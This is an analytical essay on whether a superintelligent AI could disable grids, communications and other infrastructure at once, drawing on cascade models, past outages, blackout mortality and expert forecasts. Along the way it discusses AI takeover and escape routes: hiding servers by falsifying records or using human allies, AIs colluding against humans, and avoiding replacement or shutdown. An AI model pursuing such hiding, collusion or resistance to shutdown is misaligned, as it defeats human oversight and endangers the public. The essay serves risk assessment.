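Five operations against one country, four of them by the same group, can't establish a general law. Jason Healey objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that Maschmeyer's pessimistic assessment leaves out several key factors. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that any operation that relies on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, and that such operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

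Even if Maschmeyer is right that hackers must give up some speed, damage or control to get more of another, a better attacker could still outdo Russia's hackers on all three. He allows for rare cases in which hackers are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky. A superintelligence would by definition have the skill, but it wouldn't necessarily have the luck.

### What an AI could change

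Much of the preparation time in these cases was human labor. In the 2015 attack, the hackers took about five months to reach the control systems and another 14 months to learn how to use them. An AI might do most of that learning in days, and could do it at every site at once. Coordination would then limit an AI less than GovAI found it limits human attackers.

Faster preparation would also make secrecy easier. If each target had a 1% monthly chance of discovering the intrusion, an AI that needed one month to prepare all 100 would have about a 37% chance of going undetected at every target, compared with 0.0006% if it needed a year. If it needed only a week, the chance would be about 79%. The figures for faster preparation are probably too high, because an intruder that does a year's work in a week is much more active and therefore easier to notice. Working faster also wouldn't shorten every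 step, since an AI that wanted to observe how a grid behaves on the coldest day of the year would have to wait for winter.

Copies of one AI would tend to make the same mistakes. If one misunderstood a common type of controller, the others probably would too, and the attack could fail at every site that used it. The comforting 99% in the earlier calculation depends on failures being independent, and in an attack by 100 copies of the same AI, they might be far from independent.

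An attacker may also have incomplete or outdated information about its targets. In 2014 the hackers overlooked the election commission's backups. A plant may be closed for repairs on the day of the attack, or an engineer may have disconnected a faulty cable that morning. Running more copies of itself would help an AI notice such changes where it could see them, but a last-minute change might come too late for the AI to adjust or leave no trace in any computer it could read.

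Defenders can make simultaneous attacks harder by changing their systems at irregular times and quickly sharing what they find. The Ukrainian power companies had the evidence they needed months before the 2015 blackout. If one of them had reported the intrusion and the others had acted on it, the hackers might have lost access to every target at once.

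## How far failures spread and how long they last

An attacker that hits only some of its targets could still do very wide damage if the failures spread by themselves. Many systems may stop working at about the same time for three reasons. In a cascade, one failure causes the next. In a common-cause failure, the systems share a component that breaks. Separate failures can also happen to coincide. Such coincidences are of no direct use to an attacker, but they can make accidents look like an attack, or the start of an attack look like accidents.

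### Italy in 2003

Shortly after 3 a.m. on September 28, 2003, a power line in Switzerland failed after electricity jumped from it to a tree. Other lines took over its load, but within half an hour they had failed too, cutting Italy off from the rest of the European grid, which had been supplying about a quarter of its electricity. The frequency fell, Italian power stations disconnected, and the national grid collapsed about two and a half minutes after it was cut off. Some 56 million people lost power.

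In 2010 the physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues used this blackout as their main example in a paper in *Nature*. They wrote that the loss of power stations shut down parts of the internet, which then caused more power stations to fail. It is doubtful that internet failures played this role in the collapse itself. The official investigation by Europe's grid operators attributed the collapse to overloaded lines and falling frequency. The collapse took minutes, while most communications equipment has batteries that last for hours. Communications failures probably mattered more during the restart, when some of those batteries had run down.

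### Two networks that depend on each other

Buldyrev's model has a power network and a communications network with the same number of nodes. A node might be a substation or an internet router. Within each network, links join random pairs of nodes, and each node has *k* links on average. Each power node has one randomly chosen partner in the communications network, and if either partner fails, so does the other. A node works only if it belongs to the largest connected group in its own network, since a substation cut off from every power station is useless.

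Suppose an attacker destroys some power nodes at random. The communications nodes paired with them also fail, which breaks up the communications network. The communications nodes that are cut off then fail too and take down their own partners in the power network. The damage passes back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail or no large working group is left.

Let *p* be the share of power nodes that survive the first blow, and *S* the share still working at the end. If nodes have *k* links on average, and each link leads to a working node with probability *S*, then a node has an average of *kS* working neighbors. In a large random network, the chance that it has none is e^(−kS). In a single network, a node works if it survives the first blow and has at least one working neighbor, so S = p(1 − e^(−kS)). In the paired networks, the node and its partner each need a working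 neighbor, so S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

The square makes the collapse abrupt. When *S* is small, 1 − e^(−kS) is roughly *kS*. The single network then gives S ≈ pkS, so even a tiny working group can survive as long as *pk* is above 1, and the network shrinks smoothly to nothing as the damage increases. In the paired networks, a node needs a working neighbor on both sides. If the chance of one is 1% on each side, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. Small groups therefore fail, and as the damage increases, the working part drops suddenly from a large size to zero.

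A single network collapses when *p*, the fraction of nodes left after the initial failure, falls to 1/*k*, where *k* is the average number of links per node. A pair of networks that depend on each other collapses at about 2.4554/*k*. With an average of three links per node, a single network collapses after losing 67% of its nodes, but the pair collapses after losing 18%. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops from about 42% to zero. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few very well-connected nodes, which protects a single network against random failures, makes paired networks more fragile, because a well-connected node may depend on a poorly connected one.

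If real infrastructure behaved like this, an AI could destroy both networks by disabling a fairly small share of one. The western US grid has about 2.67 links per node, and the formula predicts that such a network collapses after losing 8%. But the model leaves out batteries, backup routes and how electricity moves. On a real grid, the next line to overload may be hundreds of kilometers from the one that failed.

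Mert Korkali and colleagues included these power flows in a 2017 study in *Scientific Reports*. The communications network in their model also reported overloads to a control center, which could reduce generation and cut off some customers before more lines disconnected. In all but the most extreme version of the model, connecting the two networks more closely made the grid less vulnerable, the opposite of what the simpler model predicts.

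The two results differ largely because the models make different assumptions about what happens to power equipment that loses its communications. The connection between the grid and its communications network mostly helps if substations keep running after losing contact, but it can spread the failure if they shut down. Engineers decide which happens, so the sudden collapse in Buldyrev's model is not a physical limit on how robust a grid can be. But neither model includes an intruder who sends false commands. An AI inside the control center could use the connection that helps in Korkali's model to overload lines deliberately.

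### One update and 8.5 million computers

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world. Gergely's *The biggest-ever global outage* describes it as a routine change that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The crashes disrupted airlines, banks, supermarkets, hospitals, police departments and television channels. These organizations had little in common except the software, so the failure didn't have to spread from one to another.

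CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers crashed every time they started, so they couldn't download the correction. Someone had to restart each of these in a special mode and delete a file. Fixing 8.5 million computers at 15 minutes each would take about 2 million hours. CrowdStrike said that about 99% of its customers' Windows machines were back online ten days after the update.

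The outage affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, which shows how much a failure's impact depends on where the shared component is installed. It is also a mild example, because nobody was trying to obstruct the repairs and the technicians had electricity and working phones.

Hicks's *Unpacking the CrowdStrike Update, Azure Outage, & More* describes a separate failure of Microsoft's Azure cloud service at about the same time as the CrowdStrike outage. Anyone who blamed CrowdStrike for every service that broke that day would have overestimated how far the effects of one update could spread.

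### The outages of November 2026

Between November 12 and 17, 2026, failures hit Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, the National Security Agency and Apple. From a distance, they looked much like the start of a simultaneous attack.

Microsoft's email and office services failed first. In July, Microsoft had installed a fix with a defect on the gateway servers that direct traffic into these services. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains that three conditions together exposed the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams app had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Nearly 14% of capacity was out of service, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, so the remaining servers each carried about 16% more traffic. When some stopped responding, their traffic moved to the others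 and overloaded them too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

The Microsoft outage was therefore a cascade inside a shared component. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained it, but iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that they failed because of a separate problem. Email was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Some British hospitals canceled operations and went back to paper records. But measurements of connection delays in Kehoe's *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* show that the wider internet kept working normally.

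The FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop the next day. The agency's head told Congress that the router accident had revealed "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. On November 16, JPMorgan blamed its online banking delays on a software bug. Its spokesman said in Associated Press' *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (2026) that other banks' transactions were slow only when they involved JPMorgan.

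An internal NSA network for classified information went down on November 17. The agency attributed the outage to routine maintenance and said its critical capabilities kept working (Los Angeles Times, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the agency had been fixing serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and some systems did not restart properly (BolNews, *NSA Classified Network Down, Campus Restricted*). The network was down until November 20, according to The New Indian Express' *Who's minding the tolling bells?* Apple's music service and app store also failed on November 17, after an internal update.

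Clayton said there had been no cyberattack and no coordinated effort by a foreign state. WFTV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that the organizations involved also found no evidence of an attack or a link. In WGCU's *What's going on with all the tech outages?* (2026), Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave the outages' short duration as another reason to doubt an attack. He would have expected criminals or a hostile state to cause much longer outages.

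Krebs suspects a less direct connection, in which AI tools are finding software flaws faster than companies can safely install the fixes, so many organizations are changing their systems in a hurry. Clayton's explanation is similar. It fits the NSA case well, since the researchers who exploited the PHP flaws had used AI, but not the two largest failures, because Microsoft's defect dated from July and the FAA was replacing an old copper connection.

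Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested superintelligence as another possible cause. Newsbomb's *Η «διαβολοεβδομάδα» του ιντερνετ* reports that he cited an unnamed technology figure who blamed "SI" because older programs can't keep up with software that rewrites itself. Mullin gave no evidence, and minutes later he said he was 98% sure there had been no cyberattack. Microsoft says AI agents did not cause its outage.

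Clusters of outages also occur by chance more often than people expect. In November 2025, *Why it feels like your favorite websites keep going down* (Eadicicco, 2025) called three widespread outages in less than a month a coincidence. The monitoring company ThousandEyes had logged 12 major outages so far that year. If outages occurred independently at that rate, any 30-day period would have about a 10% chance of containing three or more, so such a cluster should appear roughly once a year.

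The 2026 cluster was more unusual. The researcher Rohit Krishnan calculated that it was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013, according to TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026). But a run that bad every 13 years could still be chance, and one failure accounts for most of the outage reports. Americans sent the website Downdetector 6.4 million reports in a week, four times the usual number, according to UA.News' *Downdetector logs 6.4 million US outage reports in a week*. About 60% concerned Microsoft, and less than 3% concerned Chase or Apple. Journalists were also looking for new failures by then, and an outage at the Marriott hotel chain's website might have received little attention in another week.

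The best explanation therefore seems to be coincidence, with rushed updates contributing modestly. The episode is still relevant to the scenario because the public had to rely on each organization's account of its own failure, and several gave very little detail. If an AI began by causing failures that looked like bad updates, it might gain some hours before anyone connected them.

### Restarting everything at once

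People who repair one system usually depend on the others. Power crews need phones or radios to tell each other which lines are safe to switch on, and phone masts need power. Utilities often have their own communications networks with backup electricity, so their crews can still talk to each other at first. The backups below are typical, though sites vary widely.

| System | Typical backup | What ends it |
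|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone mast | Batteries for 2 to 8 hours | Many sites have no generator |
| Substation controls | Batteries for about 8 hours | Crews can't reach every site to recharge them |
| Waterworks | About a day of water in tanks, and generators for some pumps | The tanks empty or the fuel runs out |
| Telephone exchange or data center | Generators with 1 to 3 days of fuel | A fuel delivery fails to arrive |
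| Hospital | Generators with 1 to 4 days of fuel | Fuel or water runs out |

Substation batteries matter most for a restart, because they power the relays and switches that engineers use to reconnect the grid. If they go flat, someone has to drive to each site. Spain's restart in 2025 took about 16 hours, longer than many of these batteries last. Backup power can be designed to last longer as a safeguard. California, for example, requires 72 hours of it for mobile networks in areas at high risk of fire.

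After a day or two, fuel becomes the main problem. Most filling stations can't pump it without electricity, and the companies that deliver it need phones and working payment systems. Power cuts also reduced fuel supplies in Texas in February 2021. During extreme cold, grid operators cut power to many customers to prevent a total collapse. Some of those customers ran gas wells and pipelines, so gas-fired power stations received even less fuel.

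Restarting can also cause new overloads. iTnews reports that waiting traffic swamped Microsoft's servers as soon as they came back. The NSA staggered its employees' arrival times so that they wouldn't all log on at once, according to CBS News' *NSA's classified internal network goes down, sources say*. When power returns to a district, every heater or air conditioner can start together and push demand to more than double its normal level. This is one reason power companies reconnect customers in small groups, which takes longer and requires good communications.

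Repair crews would also be scarce. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, about 67,000 utility workers helped restore power in the northeastern United States, many of them from other regions and Canada. If those places had blackouts too, they would keep their crews at home. Grounded aircraft would delay specialists and spare parts, and emergency teams might lose the satellite phones they normally use as a backup.

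CSIS expects a large attack to disrupt the digital communications that government agencies would use to respond, so it proposes a physical operations center where officials from CISA, the Energy Department, the FBI and the armed forces would work side by side. The center would help at the national level, but a local power company would still need a way to reach its crews.

A combined outage of a few hours would be little worse than several separate ones, because most backups would still be working. After about three days, it would be much worse than separate outages. The week-long blackout that GovAI studied would outlast nearly every backup in the table unless fuel deliveries continued.

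### Comparing the damage with past disasters

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) rates 12 hypothetical AI disasters, taken from earlier writing about loss of control, by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard the harm is to stop. The paper uses economic impact as a stand-in for both, with past disasters as a guide to the likely cost.

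Stix and colleagues divided loss-of-control scenarios into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and means human extinction. They say the boundaries are not exact, and they don't estimate how likely any scenario is. A successful simultaneous attack would probably count as bounded, since people could eventually shut the AI out and repair the damage.

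The cost of a failure is a reasonable guide to how severe it is, but not to how long it will last. The consulting firm Anderson Economic Group estimated that the Microsoft outage cost about $7 billion, but it was over in a day. An AI that quietly kept control of a few data centers might cost much less but be far harder to stop.

Past disasters are also a weaker guide when several sectors fail together. Adding up the separate costs of a GPS outage, a blackout and an email outage would probably overstate the damage for the first day or so, because a factory without electricity loses little more when its email fails. Later, the sum would probably be too low. Past disasters mostly struck one region or one service, while the rest of the country sent crews, fuel and money. The cost estimates reflect that help, which a wider attack would reduce.

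### Deaths in long blackouts

Official counts of blackout deaths are often too low because they mostly include obvious cases, such as people poisoned by generator fumes. Officials attributed six deaths in New York City to the August 2003 blackout. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later compared deaths in the city with the number normally expected and found about 90 extra, an increase of 28%. Most of these were from disease rather than accidents. Texas officials counted 246 deaths from the 2021 winter storm, many from cold in homes without power.

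The best modern evidence about a very long blackout comes from Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria cut power to the whole island in September 2017. Some customers waited about 11 months to get it back. The government at first reported 64 deaths, but researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths by February 2018, about 0.09% of the population. The hurricane also destroyed homes and roads, so the blackout caused only some of these deaths. On the other hand, the toll might have been higher without the food, fuel and repair crews that came from outside.

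At the same death rate, roughly 300,000 people would die across the whole United States. People discussing grid attacks often cite a much higher estimate, that a year without electricity would kill up to 90% of Americans. This estimate became prominent at a congressional hearing in 2008, when a congressman described a novel in which most of the population dies after a nuclear explosion high above the country destroys its electronics. William Graham, who chaired a government commission on that threat, replied that the novel's estimate was in the right range. He reasoned that a rural economy without modern infrastructure might support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time.

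The 90% death estimate is a guess about how many people the land could feed without modern technology, and it doesn't model who would die, when or why. It also assumes that almost nothing works for a year, although people could restore some power stations, move generators to waterworks and import food. A national blackout lasting months could plausibly kill millions, especially if water treatment and food deliveries stopped, but no past event shows how many. For deaths to approach 90%, an AI would have to keep defeating repairs across the whole country for most of that year and keep foreign help out.

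## Whether greater intelligence gets round the limits

Supporters of the scenario can answer almost every obstacle described so far by saying that a superintelligence would find a way round it. This claim is hard to test because nobody can list the methods that no human has thought of. The best argument for it comes from chess.

### Losing to moves nobody can predict

A novice who plays a grandmaster can't say which moves will win the game, but can be almost sure of losing. The formula for chess ratings predicts, from ratings alone, that a player rated 800 points below an opponent will score about 1% of the available points (1/(1 + 10^(800/400))). Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity's defeat by a superintelligence is about as predictable as a human's loss to Stockfish, a leading chess program. If they are right, being unable to see how an AI would get past an air gap is little reason to think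 it couldn't.

The argument has some historical support. An engineer in 1800 who listed every way to send an order across an ocean would have left out radio, because nobody knew about radio waves. Engineers have also misjudged machines they designed themselves. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported that a program could change data it had no permission to touch by reading nearby parts of the computer's memory many times in quick succession. Manufacturers had packed the memory cells so tightly that the cells disturbed each other. Engineers can be wrong about whether a barrier protects a particular machine, even when the barrier looks like a physical limit.

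Chess players start with equal pieces, however. A grandmaster with an extra queen would normally beat even the best program in a slow game, and anyone who knows the right moves at tic-tac-toe can hold a superintelligence to a draw. The argument therefore depends on how large humanity's head start is and how much skill can affect the outcome. An AI with no army, factories or territory starts far behind, but it could choose when to attack, and its disadvantage may shrink every year as people connect AI to more of the economy.

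If nobody can foresee how a superintelligence would win, the comparison also gives no reason to expect it to win by grounding aircraft and blacking out cities. The argument supports the claim that a superintelligence would win somehow much more than the claim that it would win this way.

### Hidden information and slow experiments

Unlike a chess player, who can see the whole board, an attacker has to find out what the target system contains. *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers the security company Kaspersky's list of about forty attacks on industrial organizations for the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery. One intruder destroyed compressors at an Israeli food producer, which took some understanding of refrigeration. The makers of a program aimed at Israeli water plants never finished the part that was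 supposed to do the damage.

A superintelligence would know all published engineering, including refrigeration. It would still have to learn about the particular plant, but this may be a weaker barrier than it sounds. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that in laboratory tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen, AI models without technical documents reached their goals in all eight scenarios, though some safeguards held. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) reports that Dragos, an industrial security company, found that several state-linked hacking groups spent 2025 mapping how control systems work. An AI that stole those groups' files could skip part of the research.

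So far, AI has mostly sped up known methods. An unidentified attacker used Claude and GPT models against Mexican government bodies, including a water utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos found that the models did not invent any new techniques for attacking industrial systems, and the attempt to reach the utility's controls failed, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence because much better models have come out since.

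Some facts come only from experiments. The United States and Israel built a physical copy of Iran's centrifuge systems to test Stuxnet before they released it, according to Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying a Financial Times article. An AI could simulate much more than Stuxnet's programmers could. But a simulation contains only what its builder knows. The hackers who attacked Kyiv's substation in 2016 failed because of a quirk they didn't know about.

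Faster thinking shortens only the time spent thinking. If an attack needs *W* months of waiting and *H* months of thinking, an AI that thinks *s* times faster needs *W* + *H*/*s* months. The hackers behind the 2015 blackout in Ukraine took 19 months. Suppose they spent 17 of those months thinking and 2 waiting for events they couldn't hurry, such as an engineer logging in. An AI that thought 1,000 times faster would still need just over two months, and a further thousandfold increase would save only about half a day. Nobody knows the real split, though, and a clever attacker would look for plans that involve less waiting.

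### Defenders with AI

The people who protect these systems will have AI too. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, argues in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that AI automates both defending software and attacking it. He thinks whoever uses a new model first has an advantage that is "significant but perishable." A defender who uses the model to repair software before anyone attacks it is much safer, while an attacker who gets the model first can hide inside systems that haven't been repaired. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that scholars tend to think cyber conflict has favored attackers, though there is no consensus, and leaves open which side AI will help more.

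If no defender had a comparable system, a superintelligence would by assumption be the first mover. If several companies had built one, it might face opponents of similar ability. But Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that a balance of power between AIs would not protect people if the AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to cooperate against humans. The defenders' own AI might then ignore an intrusion or help with it.

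This reply also assumes that AIs from competing companies could discover a shared interest and act on it without anyone noticing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did find a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. But they all came from one company, and they left plenty of evidence.

### Judging a method that nobody can name

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains why the risk from unforeseen methods is so hard to quantify. It sorts possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts can estimate the chance of an event they can describe, even one without precedent, but not the chance of an event missing from their list. People tend to fill that list with events like those they have already seen.

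Carpenter and colleagues propose moving as many disasters as possible from the unimagined group to the imagined one. One team would write detailed scenarios, and a separate team of insurance specialists would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive bomb in Atlanta, with the street corner and wind direction specified. Carpenter and colleagues expect this work to correct exaggeration as well as complacency, because a detailed scenario shows steps that are easy to miss in a vague one.

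This method can help with the simultaneous-attack scenario, which people can describe, but it can't settle how much probability to reserve for ideas no one has had. Reserving none would be overconfident, but reserving nearly all of it, as Yudkowsky and Soares in effect do, makes evidence about real aircraft and power grids almost irrelevant.

### Famous proofs and physical attacks

In 2026 AI produced surprises of the kind the chess argument predicts. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture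 about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). These results leave no reasonable doubt that AI can find methods that experts have missed.

Mathematics suits AI better than attacking a power station does, because a mathematician needs no secret facts about the world and nobody changes the problem overnight. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, as its *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records. But no computer can certify in advance that an attack will work on equipment the attacker has never seen.

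Failure also does more harm in an attack than in a search for a proof. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. An AI that makes 5,000 independent attempts at a proof has a 99% chance of finding one, because it can discard the failures. If an attacker has the same chance per attempt, but each failure carries a 10% risk of exposure, its chance of succeeding before anyone notices is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1), or about 1%.

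Attacking software is much more like doing mathematics, because an AI with a copy of a program can attack it in private as often as it likes and see immediately whether it has succeeded. The skills behind the proofs should therefore carry over well to finding software flaws and, as the attack on HAWK suggests, to breaking cryptography. They should help less with attacking a substation if its wiring diagram is twenty years out of date.

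Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against treating exceptional performance on a cognitive task as evidence of a complete path to extinction. They want a separate argument for each step, including how the harm spreads and why people can't stop it or recover. The proofs are strong evidence for the steps that consist of reasoning about known rules, so they make it more plausible that a superintelligence could gain access to these systems, but they have little bearing on how long a blackout would last.

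### The attacker's own power supply

An AI runs on chips that need constant electricity and cooling, and they would overheat within minutes if the cooling stopped. The largest AI data centers draw around a gigawatt, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces. If the grid failed, a site of that size would need 24 million kilowatt-hours a day from its own generators. Diesel generators produce about 4 kilowatt-hours per liter, so they would burn 6 million liters a day, or 200 truckloads of 30,000 liters each. The trucks would need drivers, working fuel depots and passable roads, and a nationwide blackout would make all three scarce within days.

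Broken chips would be a slower problem. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a training run on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions, and only three needed much human work. An AI that lost 10% of its chips each year and got no new ones would still have 59% after five years. To make replacements, it would need chip factories, which rely on extremely pure materials and machines that very few companies can build.

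A few copies of the AI could survive on much less power. A server with eight AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so 50 kilowatts of solar panels and a large set of batteries might keep one server running in a sunny place. But an AI reduced to a few servers would have lost most of the copies that let it study many targets at once, and billions of people would know it was their enemy.

### Waiting until robots can do the work

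The AI could avoid this problem by waiting until machines can replace the people it depends on. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the AI turns on humanity only in 2030, after robots have taken over much of industry. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a gradual change, in which AI first directs human workers and robots later take over the physical work. During the first stage, an AI could run much of the economy but still need people to survive.

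The wait depends heavily on how fast robots could build more robots. Suppose an AI needed 100 million versatile robots to maintain its power, mines, transport and chip factories, and began with 1 million. Reaching 100 million would take about 6.6 years if the number doubled every year, or about 1.7 years if it doubled every three months. Nobody knows how many robots would be enough. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, but most are arms that stay in one place and repeat a few movements.

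Waiting for years would also be risky for an AI, because developers replace their models every few months. Its owner might switch it off, or a rival might become more capable. An escaped copy could avoid retirement, but it would have to hide and pay for its own computing.

A long wait would also change the scenario. An AI whose robots already ran the power stations would not need to break into them, and the crews who could have worked the breakers by hand would be gone. The attack would be easiest after people had removed the design safeguards themselves.

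### Sparing or threatening instead

An AI that attacked without waiting could try to spare the equipment it needs. It would have to protect far more than its data centers, which depend on power lines, gas supplies, water and repair crews. Cascading power failures can spread further than an attacker intends, so the AI would probably have to separate its part of the grid before attacking the rest. A data center that kept working during a nationwide blackout would also be easy to find, and the staff of the power station supplying it could stop work.

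Karnofsky suggests ways for an AI to hide. Human allies could rent property and servers on its behalf, or it could use a company's own machines and falsify the records so that it seemed to be doing its normal work. It could also spread itself across many sites, some of them underground. These methods might keep people from finding the AI, but its servers would still need electricity and cooling, even underground.

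Threats would do less damage to the AI's own supplies than attacks would, because people would stay at work. Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that warns about extinction risks, points to the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's roughly 9 million inhabitants. The Netherlands then surrendered. The example shows that conquerors don't have to kill most of the people they defeat. However, the German army had already invaded, and it stayed to occupy the country. An AI with only software has no army, and Ukraine has endured years of attacks on its grid without surrendering.

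A government could also respond to threats by cutting the power to data centers. Karnofsky thinks an AI might build up enough weapons and human allies at a base of its own to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. That would give the AI leverage, but it would have acquired the base before the strike, by means other than hacking infrastructure.

People's growing dependence on AI could give it leverage too. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Bill Gates warned in December 2026 that people can't simply switch AI infrastructure off, because hospitals could lose power and national cyber defenses could stop working. An AI would have less to gain by destroying anything as it became harder to switch off.

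### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND's 2025 study lists four conditions for extinction, one of which is that the AI can keep operating without people. Vermeer, who worked on the study with an engineer and a mathematician, describes their method in Scientific American. They started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction in these ways, leaving aside whether it would try.

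They ruled out nuclear war as a way to kill everyone. They considered disease a plausible threat, although some communities would isolate themselves and be hard to reach. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, but they thought industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible. None of the scenarios could happen by accident, and an AI would have to meet all four conditions to succeed. But he thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without intending to. He opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits, and recommends safety research and precautions that would also help against other dangers, such as reducing nuclear arsenals.

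Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND's team underestimated the AI. The researchers gave no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods, and the critics doubt that people can predict the plans of something much smarter than they are. They also dispute RAND's view that spreading a disease widely enough would require capable robots, arguing that an AI could hire or deceive people to do the work.

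The criticism is partly fair, because three researchers' failure to find a sure route to extinction doesn't show that no route exists. But commenters on the Observatory's post asked for a concrete method that RAND had missed, and the Observatory concedes in the post that calculations would do little to prove or disprove such a scenario. Given that concession, it is hard for the Observatory to call RAND's conclusion "vastly overconfident" without being open to the same charge.

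Neither side settles whether an AI could disable infrastructure and weapons. RAND didn't treat a combined strike on grids, aircraft and satellites as a route to extinction, and its conditions for extinction are stricter than such a strike would need. Blacking out a continent for a week, for example, would not require an AI to outlive humanity.

### Why blackouts come second

Many people who expect an AI catastrophe pay little attention to attacks on infrastructure, because such attacks would expose the AI while leaving nearly everyone alive. An AI that meant to kill people would have more direct methods, and if it meant to rule them instead, it would want to keep power stations, factories and communications working.

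Karnofsky compares the AIs in his scenario to rebels who avoid isolated, doomed attacks while they gather strength. Disabling other people's equipment might then be useful near the end, to stop armed forces from interfering with the AIs' main operation, and it might need to work for only a few hours.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could, without any attack, hand over one important decision after another until they had permanently lost the ability to take them back, perhaps while remaining healthy and rich. They stress that delegation alone doesn't prove this will happen, since institutions may keep the power to change course. A sudden blackout would be a mistake for an AI gaining influence this way, because it would give people a strong reason to disconnect AI from everything important.

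### What experts and forecasters predict

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey. It covered 272 experts in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts assessed 24 kinds of risk for the following five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than 1 million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilization.

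Assuming governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts gave a 21.0% chance of catastrophic harm from people using AI for cyberattacks and weapons, including biological and autonomous weapons. They gave a 21.5% chance of such harm from AI with dangerous capabilities, whether through misuse, an accident or an AI with its own goals. Both figures fell to 12% when the experts assumed affordable precautions instead. The categories overlap, so the figures can't be added together. The researchers say the numbers summarize beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies.

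Estimates of the risk depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. Forecasters in tournaments that set the threshold at roughly 800 million deaths gave estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, at least 60 times lower than the survey's 21%. The survey set its threshold at $100 billion in damage. The week-long blackout that GovAI studied would cause that much damage and involve only one kind of target.

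The investment firm Bridgewater is more worried about the near future. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the firm's November statement that it manages money on the basis of "a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within the next year." If that risk stayed the same each year, the chance of at least one such attack in five years would be 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87%. The survey's 21% over five years equals about 4.6% a year, roughly a seventh of Bridgewater's rate.

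The gap doesn't necessarily mean the two groups disagree. An attack could destabilize an economy without costing $100 billion, and most of the jump in AI's hacking ability came after the survey. Bridgewater also uses its figure as an assumption for managing investments, and a fund may prepare for a danger partly because being unprepared would be so expensive.

VandeHei and Allen also spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, business, AI and security. All of them expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. The best case the journalists heard was regular outages and small scares, such as losing air travel or access to a bank for a day, which counts as disruption on the scale used for this scenario.

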